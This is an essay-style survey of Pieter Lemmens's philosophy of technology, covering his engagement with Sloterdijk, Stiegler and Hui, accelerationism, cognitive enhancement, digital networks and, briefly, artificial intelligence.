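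People tend to notice a sphere when it stops protecting them. Sloterdijk's example is poison gas in the First World War, which turned breathable air into something that armies had to think about and provide. The Anthropocene does the same for the whole biosphere. In a 1989 book, Sloterdijk compared modern history to a play whose actors ignore the stage until their acting begins to ruin it.

Sloterdijk argues that cultures have so far protected their own members against nature and outsiders, but that this no longer works when everyone depends on one damaged biosphere. He therefore calls for "co-immunity", a system of protection that covers the whole planet. He also distinguishes allotechnology, which forces nature to serve purposes foreign to it, from homeotechnology, which works with natural processes, and speculates that a homeotechnological civilisation might multiply what the Earth can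 support. He admits that all this may be too much for human beings as they now are, but adds that they have only ever grown up by facing problems too big for them. Lemmens and Hui remark that he "never gets very specific about the details" of the politics this would require.

The technical side is also vague, because a technique can closely follow nature's own mechanisms and still serve domination. Genetic engineers use the cell's own machinery, which looks like a good example of cooperation with nature, but in 2014 Lemmens had described how companies used this technology to take seed and knowledge away from farmers.

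### Borders and health

Lemmens and Hui see Sloterdijk's and Stiegler's proposals as closely related. Both thinkers accept that enframing describes the present, and both reject Heidegger's hope for a relation to Being more original than any technology. They hold that only a transformed technology can undo the damage, and Lemmens and Hui agree. But Lemmens and Hui prefer Stiegler on one important point, because people have to be able to pay attention to the planet before they can cooperate to protect it, and Sloterdijk says almost nothing about how industry wears this ability down.

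Lemmens and Hui object more strongly to Sloterdijk's politics. In January 2016, after hundreds of thousands of refugees had reached Germany, Sloterdijk told the magazine *Cicero* that Europeans had not learned to praise borders and had no moral obligation to destroy themselves. Lemmens and Hui treat this as a test of his theory of foam. A bubble needs a border to have an inside, but they fear that a politics built on this image blurs the line between coexistence and fascism. They want coexistence to mean communication and coalition. In the later article, they ask whether the problem is that Sloterdijk starts from space and protection, whereas Stiegler starts from time and from how individuals develop together with a group.

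The mention of fascism goes too far, since every state with a border distinguishes insiders from outsiders, and a membrane can be more or less open. A better objection is that Sloterdijk is inconsistent. He had asked humanity to replace local protection with a global immune system that protects everyone, which would include refugees. Holding that Europe's first duty is to protect itself contradicts that proposal.

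Lemmens and Hui also criticize Stiegler. They observe that he too writes like a physician who diagnoses a society and prescribes a cure. They ask what counts as a healthy society and how a democracy could decide this, a difficulty Plato avoided by leaving the decision to a philosopher-king. They do not try to answer the question.

### Accelerationism and the problem of scale

*Apocalypse, Now!* ends with the question of what to do. It first discusses two pessimistic views of small-scale action. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov holds that no individual effort can challenge Silicon Valley and that only a body like the European Union could, though he does not expect it to. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams instead propose accelerationism, a left-wing programme for taking over advanced technology and automation to get beyond capitalism.

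According to Lemmens and Hui, Srnicek and Williams saw the protests that followed Occupy Wall Street as "micropolitics", such as urban gardening and living on discarded food, which cannot scale up far enough to threaten capitalism. On this view, anarchists who make a virtue of individual action limit their own strength, and capitalism easily absorbs what they do. Srnicek and Williams took inspiration instead from Cybersyn, the Chilean socialist government's project in the early 1970s to use computers to help manage the economy. They demand full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic.

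The reply is brief and rather scornful. Lemmens and Hui say that, except on the work ethic, the programme matches the agenda of the Chinese Communist Party, and that it rests on a simple "if not naïve" understanding of technology. They doubt that earlier forms of resistance were futile, and they find it cynical of intellectuals to call them futile from behind a computer while giving up direct action in the street. They find it grotesque to propose "fully appropriating" Facebook or Google, as if high technology had to lead beyond capitalism.

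The comparison with China proves little, because two movements can both want automation without sharing a mistake, and a basic income is hardly typical of Chinese policy. Stiegler's theory contains a better argument, which Lemmens and Hui do not spell out here. Full automation with a basic income would give people money and free time, but their knowledge would remain in machines that somebody else designs. By Stiegler's standard, this could complete proletarianization. Srnicek and Williams could reply that people need free time to learn. The disagreement would then be about who gets to understand and redesign the machines. The two sides are closer on that question than the tone suggests, because Lemmens and Hui also want to turn the digital networks to new purposes.

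Their alternative begins with locality, meaning personal contact and concrete projects, which they think grand revolutionary plans neglect. They then turn to the state, because the bank rescues of 2008 showed that governments can still act on a large scale when they want to. Lemmens and Hui also call governments "pawns" of global oligarchies, with Greece as the saddest case, but they see no other institution except multinational companies that can mobilise resources for large projects.

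The last part is the "internation", a term Stiegler took from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who used it in 1920 when arguing that nations should help one another and give up some of their sovereignty. Stiegler imagines it first as an alliance of scholars who would refuse to serve the economic war between countries, sign a peace treaty backed by a new legislative body, and rebuild digital networks as tools of cooperation. Lemmens and Hui go further, "most likely in deviation from Stiegler's own intentions", and ask whether the internation could lead to a global commons of knowledge and eventually to a common world authority.

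I do not think this answers the problem of scale, and Lemmens and Hui partly concede the point. A page after defending the older forms of resistance, they write that the micropolitics of the anti-globalisation movement is "no longer effective for dealing with the Anthropocene", which is Srnicek and Williams's premise. Locality cannot resolve the difficulty, which was how local projects could add up to action on a larger scale. States have the necessary scale, but Lemmens and Hui do not explain how citizens could win them back from the oligarchies.

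The proposal for an internation is also circular. Lemmens and Hui complain that research funders have steered international cooperation between universities towards commercial value. They say that universities must change their teaching, research and funding before an internation can work. But the internation was supposed to provide an alliance strong enough to change how states and markets fund research. Lemmens and Hui say they do not pretend to know what is to be done.

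### Cosmotechnics

The *Krisis* article closes with a different problem that a world authority with a reformed technology could create. Sloterdijk and Stiegler both describe technology in universal terms, as what made human beings human everywhere. Lemmens and Hui ask whether this leads to a single, homogeneous technological culture. Anthropologists such as Philippe Descola and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro had argued that peoples differ in what they take nature to be, not only in their opinions about one nature that science describes. Hui makes a parallel claim about technology.

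Hui's thesis of cosmotechnics is that technology is not one universal thing, because each culture ties it to its own view of the cosmos and of morality. The architecture journal Footprint quotes his definition of cosmotechnics as the unification of the cosmic and moral order through technical activities. A story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* could illustrate this. A cook has used the same knife for nineteen years without sharpening it, because he lets it follow the natural openings in the ox. He says he cares about the Dao, the way of things, which goes beyond skill. For him, using the tool well and living rightly are the same thing. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui argues that globalisation has been largely one-sided, spreading one region's way of knowing by economic and technical means as if it were everyone's.

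Lemmens took up the idea in a special issue of the journal *Angelaki*, published in August 2020, the month Stiegler died. Digital Milieu's *Angelaki special issue (Vol 25, No.4)* (2020) lists an introduction by Hui, an article by Stiegler, and an editorial and an article by Lemmens. The collection later became Hui and Lemmens's book *Cosmotechnics*.

In his article Lemmens reads Hui as combining Heidegger and Stiegler. For Heidegger, an understanding of Being comes before any device and determines what people will build. People can prepare for a change in that understanding but cannot bring it about themselves. Lemmens, borrowing from Sloterdijk, calls this the vertical dimension of technology. Stiegler defends the horizontal dimension, in which tools accumulate and make new kinds of thought possible. He thinks, for example, that Greek philosophy could not have arisen without the alphabet,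 which Heidegger ignored when he traced Western thinking to a beginning in Greece.

Hui keeps both dimensions and makes both plural. He accepts from Leroi-Gourhan that all human groups move functions from the body into tools. Leroi-Gourhan explained the differences between their techniques by local circumstances, and Hui adds that a culture's cosmology also drives and limits what it invents. So there is no single history of Being that everyone must trace back to Greece, and thinkers in China and other cultures can look for another direction in their own traditions.

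Lemmens questions how a cosmology differs from an understanding of Being, and he notices that Hui keeps explaining cosmotechnics with words such as "thinking" and "spirit", which sound more like Heidegger than Stiegler. Even so, he welcomes the concept as a correction to the Western bias of Stiegler and Sloterdijk, and concludes that a diversity of technologies depends first on a diversity of ways of thinking. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his 2022 reply to Romele, where he insisted on the priority of technology over language and society. If a cosmology can direct invention without merely being a product of earlier inventions, Romele was right that technology is one condition of thought among several.

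The Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton objects that the cultures Hui wants to consult formed during the Holocene, the stable epoch that is now ending. Nobody in ancient China faced a disrupted Earth system, and it may be too late, as he puts it, to exhume the corpse of Confucius. Lemmens grants in the editorial that non-Western cultures are as disoriented as the West and that Western technology long ago transformed most of them. He answers that Hui does not want to restore an old cosmology, and that old traditions can offer hints for inventing new practices, particularly about how technical work and moral life belong together.

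This is a fair answer to the charge of nostalgia, but it makes the thesis harder to test. To show that cosmology shaped a technique and local circumstances did not, Hui would have to compare societies with similar climates, resources and economies but different views of the cosmos, and see whether their tools developed differently. Traditional Chinese medicine, which another contributor to the issue discusses, is a promising case because its practitioners understand the body through a wider cosmic order. It is much less clear how cosmology would make a Chinese power station or computer chip different from one built elsewhere.

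### The 2023 article on Sloterdijk

Lemmens returned to Sloterdijk with two younger colleagues. In *Peter Sloterdijk’s Philosophy of Technology*, Ferreira de Barros, Pavanini and Lemmens (2023) argue that Sloterdijk deserves a place among the philosophers of technology, although he does not see himself as one. He examines particular things, from stone tools to space stations, as the empirical turn recommends, but he also asks what made technical behaviour possible at all, which followers of that turn generally do not.

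The article brings out a difference between Sloterdijk and Stiegler that the work with Hui had not emphasized. Stiegler holds that human beings begin with a lack and need tools to make up for it. Sloterdijk rejects this picture, which he knew from the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, and describes human beings as creatures of luxury. He argues that their bodily weakness was a result of technology, not the reason for it. This order is more plausible as an account of evolution, since an animal that could not survive without tools would have died out before inventing any.

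Human beings also have to train themselves. Sloterdijk now uses "anthropotechnics" for every repeated exercise that changes the person who performs it, from table manners to meditation. People formed by one set of exercises choose the exercises for the next generation, so a community is always deciding, knowingly or not, what kind of people it will produce. This again raises the 1999 lecture's question of who does the forming, but without the talk of breeding.

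Ferreira de Barros and colleagues admit that the idea of homeotechnology risks being "overly vague and unduly optimistic". They try to make it more concrete with examples from Sloterdijk's *Die Reue des Prometheus* (2023): renewable energy, food produced by microbes, and tiny devices that turn everyday movements into electricity. Sloterdijk does not call these homeotechnologies himself. They also report Stiegler's complaint that Sloterdijk has no concept of the pharmakon and shows hubris in seeing opportunities in a catastrophe. The example of biofuels supports Stiegler's criticism, because they looked like cooperation with nature until food prices rose.

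## Digital technology, the human mind and artificial intelligence, 2015–2026

Sloterdijk's claim that people form themselves through technique applies to thinking as well as behaviour. In 2015 Lemmens turned to techniques that act on the mind directly, beginning with drugs and devices meant to improve it.

### Improving and copying the mind

Cognitive enhancement means using drugs, brain stimulation or implants to improve memory, attention or reasoning. Critics often warn that it would damage human nature, while defenders say people should be free to improve on what nature gave them. In *Cognitive Enhancement and Anthropotechnological Change*, Lemmens (2015) argues that this debate overlooks technogenesis, the formation of humans through technology, which means there is no purely natural mind to damage or improve.

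Lemmens sees these technologies as new because they work inwards. An implant sits inside the head, unlike writing, which stores memory on paper. He assumes that enhancement will mostly happen under "cognitive capitalism", an economy that profits mainly from people's knowledge and attention, so he considers the proletarianization of thinking a crucial issue. He suggests that people should approach enhancement as one of Foucault's techniques of the self.

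The philosopher Andy Clark, whose *Natural-Born Cyborgs* Lemmens cites, also holds that humans have always merged with their tools, and an enthusiast can take this as a reason to welcome the next one. Because this premise about human nature does not favour either side, Lemmens's case for caution rests on proletarianization, which fits some enhancements better than others. An implant that did a person's arithmetic could replace a skill, but a drug that helps a student concentrate might help her acquire one. The greater danger of the drug is that she would have to take it because her competitors do.

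Whole-brain emulation is a much more radical proposal. Engineers would copy a person's mind by scanning the brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) assume that this will work and that the copy will be the same person, but they conclude that it would not end the fear of death.

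Their theory of that fear comes from the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Like other animals, humans are driven to survive, but they can also foresee that they will die. They cope by repressing the thought and seeking a legacy that will outlast them, such as a scientific discovery or a nation.

Linssen and Lemmens argue that a copied mind would still need a body, either a robot or a simulated one. In their view, the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement are so densely connected to those involved in planning and judgement that nobody could copy the thinking part alone. They also argue that people say prices "go up" partly from having watched water rise in a cup as children.

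Both the computer and the body could then sustain the fear. Anyone with access to the computer could delete the person. Backups could not make survival certain, but they would make death a matter of degree, because someone restored from a year-old copy would lose a year. The body would remain a constraint, since any body makes some actions possible and rules out others. Linssen and Lemmens also describe a virtual reality study in which researchers promised to store participants' avatars for generations in a "digital vault". When the participants learned this was untrue, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study.

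The point about the computer is convincing, but the one about the body is weaker. In Becker's theory the body frightens people because it ages and falls ill. An avatar does not have to age or fall ill, and its owner could find it frustrating without thinking of death. The participants in the study may have resented being deceived. A more serious problem is the assumption that the copy would be the same person. The best-studied scanning method destroys the brain, so anyone who doubts that assumption has good reason to fear the procedure itself.

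The paper is a poor guide to Lemmens's own theory. Linssen is the first author, and the paper does not draw on Stiegler. It also describes our basic biology as "essentially fixed from the time of conception", which is hard to reconcile with Lemmens's other work.

### Who gains from digital networks

Lemmens's work on networks draws on autonomist Marxism, a tradition with Italian roots that traces social change to workers' own struggles rather than to parties or the state. Its best-known authors are Antonio Negri and Michael Hardt. *Technological Mediation and Power* (Bantwal Rao, Jongerden and colleagues, 2015), an article on which Lemmens is the third of four authors, contrasts this tradition with two other views of technology and power.

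One view, Verbeek's, is that people cannot escape the power technology has over them, but can influence what it makes of them by using it deliberately. The other is that of Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, who argues that designs have social interests built into them. For example, pavements without ramps left disability a private problem until campaigners and legislators made it a public one.

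Verbeek and Feenberg both end by calling for more democratic design. Bantwal Rao and colleagues think this leaves capitalism in place, and they define resistance as practice that subverts production itself. They argue that industry has no incentive to make innovation much more democratic unless the market or a public institution forces it to. That is a large exception, because public institutions forced the change to the pavements. The article has nonetheless had some influence. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* lists it among the best critiques of postphenomenology, along with the 2016 paper by Zwier, Blok and Lemmens.

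Lemmens (2015) gives his own version of the argument in *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*. *Foundations of Science* published the article online in October 2015 and printed the exchange about it in 2017. The article concerns the "general intellect", a phrase Marx used once in his notebooks for the scientific knowledge that industry builds into machines. Workers encounter this knowledge as something alien that belongs to their employer.

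Negri and others reversed the idea, arguing that in an economy based on information and communication, the decisive knowledge is back in workers' heads, which makes them less dependent on capital. Hardt and Negri even see cooperation through digital networks as a model for global democracy.

Franco Berardi, who belongs to the same movement, comes to the opposite conclusion. He argues that online information grows without limit while people have only limited time to take it in. Workers who must always be connected adapt their minds to the network's pace, and Berardi blames this for anxiety, depression and attention disorders, and for leaving workers too scattered to develop solidarity. He recommends a politics that resembles therapy and at one point proposes "radical passivity".

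Lemmens largely accepts Berardi's diagnosis, which is close to Stiegler's, but rejects Berardi's passivity. He thinks Berardi lacks a theory of how people and technology change each other, and so cannot explain how to change the networks from within. Lemmens finds that theory in Stiegler's idea of the pharmakon. He had argued in 2009 that internet users can send as well as receive, and he now adds that they can label material for others and choose when to use it. He also adds WikiLeaks to his early signs of a better use, which already included free software and Wikipedia.

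Stiegler hoped that governments and public institutions would support new ways of working together. Lemmens calls this "more than a bit naive" at a time when, in his view, capital and the state are waging a class war together. He argues that change has to come from below, or more realistically from the "dissident and least proletarianized factions" of the workforce. He offers no programme but asks how people could redesign the networks to slow life down, leave time for reflection and encourage solidarity. Fifteen months later, however, he and Hui looked to the state for change in *Apocalypse, Now!*.

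### Milberry's and Verbeek's objections

Kate Milberry, who works in Feenberg's tradition, doubts that the pharmakon is an adequate diagnosis of workers' problems. She argues that capitalist social relations are built into technology, so people must change those relations before they can change the technology. In her view, they can do this only through an ethic of care, or love. According to Lemmens, she also thinks that the general intellect explains more than he allowed.

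In his reply, *Love and Realism*, Lemmens (2015) denies that workers' knowledge will free them automatically. He argues that networks currently disempower knowledge workers far more than they empower them, and that only active political work on the technology could reverse this. He cites the political theorist Jodi Dean, who took part in Occupy and attributed its success to people gathering outside, not to social media. Hardt and Negri had themselves recently written that nothing online can replace physical presence.

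Lemmens agrees that a better society needs love, including what Aristotle called *philia*, the friendship that holds a political community together. But he says "good Marxists" should first ask what conditions produce love, and he thinks digital capitalism is destroying those conditions.

Both of them therefore face a circular problem, because people need solidarity to change the networks that weaken it. Lemmens's appeal to the least proletarianized workers offers a partial way out, since programmers who still understand the machines could start changing the networks without waiting for everyone else. However, he admits that the hackers he admires are not necessarily against capitalism.

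The evidence for his main claim is also thin. He refers to a "vast and growing body of empirically based literature", but most of the works he names are critical books for general readers, such as Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows*. These books can give good reasons to worry about distraction and corporate control, but showing that networks disempower knowledge workers on balance would require comparing the workers' skills, pay and bargaining power before and after the networks arrived.

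Verbeek (2015), in *The Struggle for Technology*, similarly complains that Lemmens applies Marxist and psychoanalytic ideas from before the digital age without studying any actual technology. He argues that closer study would show that people increasingly deal with digital technologies critically, and that these technologies can also create political awareness. He mentions the "Facebook revolutions" in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, though he warns against overestimating what social media did there. He also remarks that Lemmens does not always make clear whether he is giving his own view or that of the authors he cites.

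Verbeek also objects to Lemmens's language of struggle. Lemmens had called for people to use digital technologies as weapons to win back their collective autonomy. Verbeek thinks this separates humans from technology again, when Stiegler's great insight was that technology helps to make them human.

Lemmens replies that he wants to use capitalism's technologies to fight it, rather than oppose the technologies themselves. Both critics had called his approach dialectical, which he denies. In Hegel's or Marx's dialectic, a later stage can overcome a conflict. But a pharmakon never stops being poisonous, so people can only keep treating its effects. He concedes that the article doesn't closely analyze particular devices, but answers that studying devices apart from the economy that produces them is just as unrealistic.

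He is right about the charge of separation, since someone can depend on a technology and still fight over who controls it. The concession about evidence matters more, because the claim that networks currently disempower people is empirical and a theory of the pharmakon cannot establish it.

*Love and Realism* also contains one of Lemmens's clearest disagreements with Stiegler, which is about capitalism. Stiegler opposed only the tendencies in capitalism that destroy knowledge and autonomy, while Lemmens wants to fight capitalism "as such". Yet he says in the same reply that technology is "originally proletarianizing" and that class struggle alone cannot explain its power to enslave. If so, some proletarianization would survive the end of capitalism, and a reformed capitalism might produce less of it than a badly run alternative. Lemmens may have good reasons to reject the whole system, but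 that rejection does not follow from the theory of the pharmakon.

### The noosphere

Lemmens later considered the networks on a planetary scale. The noosphere is human thought seen as a layer around the Earth, comparable to the biosphere. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century, and Stiegler returned to both thinkers in his last years. In an earlier article, Lemmens had reported Stiegler's view that digital capitalism was causing an "environmental crisis of the spirit".

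In *Re-orienting the noösphere*, Lemmens (2018) brings that crisis together with the ecological one. Its subtitle proposes "a new role for digital media" in meeting humanity's responsibility for the biosphere. In the conference abstract *From Geocide to Geocare*, Lemmens (2020) recommends the related concept of the technosphere, which treats technology as a planetary phenomenon on which the Earth's future as a life-support system depends.

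The noosphere is a risky concept for someone with Lemmens's view of digital networks. It suggests that humanity thinks as a whole, or could learn to, but in 2015 he described networks that scatter people's attention and serve their owners. Sloterdijk's joke that an e-mail to humanity would be undeliverable also applies to the noosphere.

According to PhilPeople's short summary, Lemmens's 2024 article, *Expanding the Noosphere and Re-elevating the Anthropos*, starts from Stiegler's diagnosis of rising entropy and his hope for a Neganthropocene. Lemmens notes that Stiegler focused on how digital technology shapes the mind.

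The title suggests that Lemmens wants to widen that focus, perhaps to other ways of changing the mind. Psychedelics are an obvious candidate, since Inference lists them among his interests and a drug is literally a pharmakon, but this is only a guess because neither the title nor the short summary mentions them.

### Artificial intelligence

Lemmens's most recent work connected with AI is *Lyotard and the 21st Century*, a special issue of the journal Technophany that he edited with Hui for the centenary of Jean-François Lyotard, the French philosopher best known for his work on postmodernism. The issue is dated 2025, but the journal published it on 25 August 2026. Its description presents Lyotard's concepts as resources for confronting AI, technological acceleration, the ecological crisis and the growing power of "techno-economic systems".

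One of these concepts is the inhuman. In the issue, Futoshi Hoshino argues that Lyotard uses the word ambivalently, for both an instrument of capitalism and a means of resisting it, which resembles the double character of Stiegler's pharmakon. Another contributor, Franziska Aigner, argues against Stiegler that philosophy cannot simply remember technics, because it never grasped technics in the first place. The description contains no position on AI attributable to Lemmens.

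His other known references to AI are minor. Lemmens and Van Den Eede list it among disruptive technologies, with robots, big data and virtual reality. The articles on networks discuss automation and algorithms. The article on enhancement is about improving human minds, though it cites *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. The paper with Linssen is about copies of human minds, not AI designed from scratch.

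PhilPeople lists no work by Lemmens with AI as its subject, and none on superintelligence, AI regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He may have said more about these topics in lectures and interviews.

Two of Lemmens's co-authors have written about AI at more length than he has, though they do not speak for him. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) discusses ChatGPT, which had surprised users with its command of language. Marco Pavanini, who worked with Lemmens on the 2023 article about Sloterdijk, applies the ideas of Sloterdijk and Stiegler to AI. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, Pavanini (2024) argues that machines which seem to reproduce our higher mental processes diminish us only if we think technology played no part in making us what we are. This argument may ease wounded pride,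 but it does not help people who lose work to machines, such as translators.

The following implications for AI are inferences from Lemmens's theory that he does not draw in these works. A language model learns from an enormous store of writing, which Stiegler would call tertiary retention. A programmer who leaves coding to a company-owned model may lose the skill, which would be proletarianization in Stiegler's sense. Marx's original idea of the general intellect would then fit better than Negri's revision, because the productive knowledge would again be in machinery owned by someone else.

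The theory would also complicate the idea of alignment, because developers cannot simply fit an AI system to people's existing values if using the system changes those values. But the theory would not help with the narrower task of checking whether a particular system does what its developers intended.
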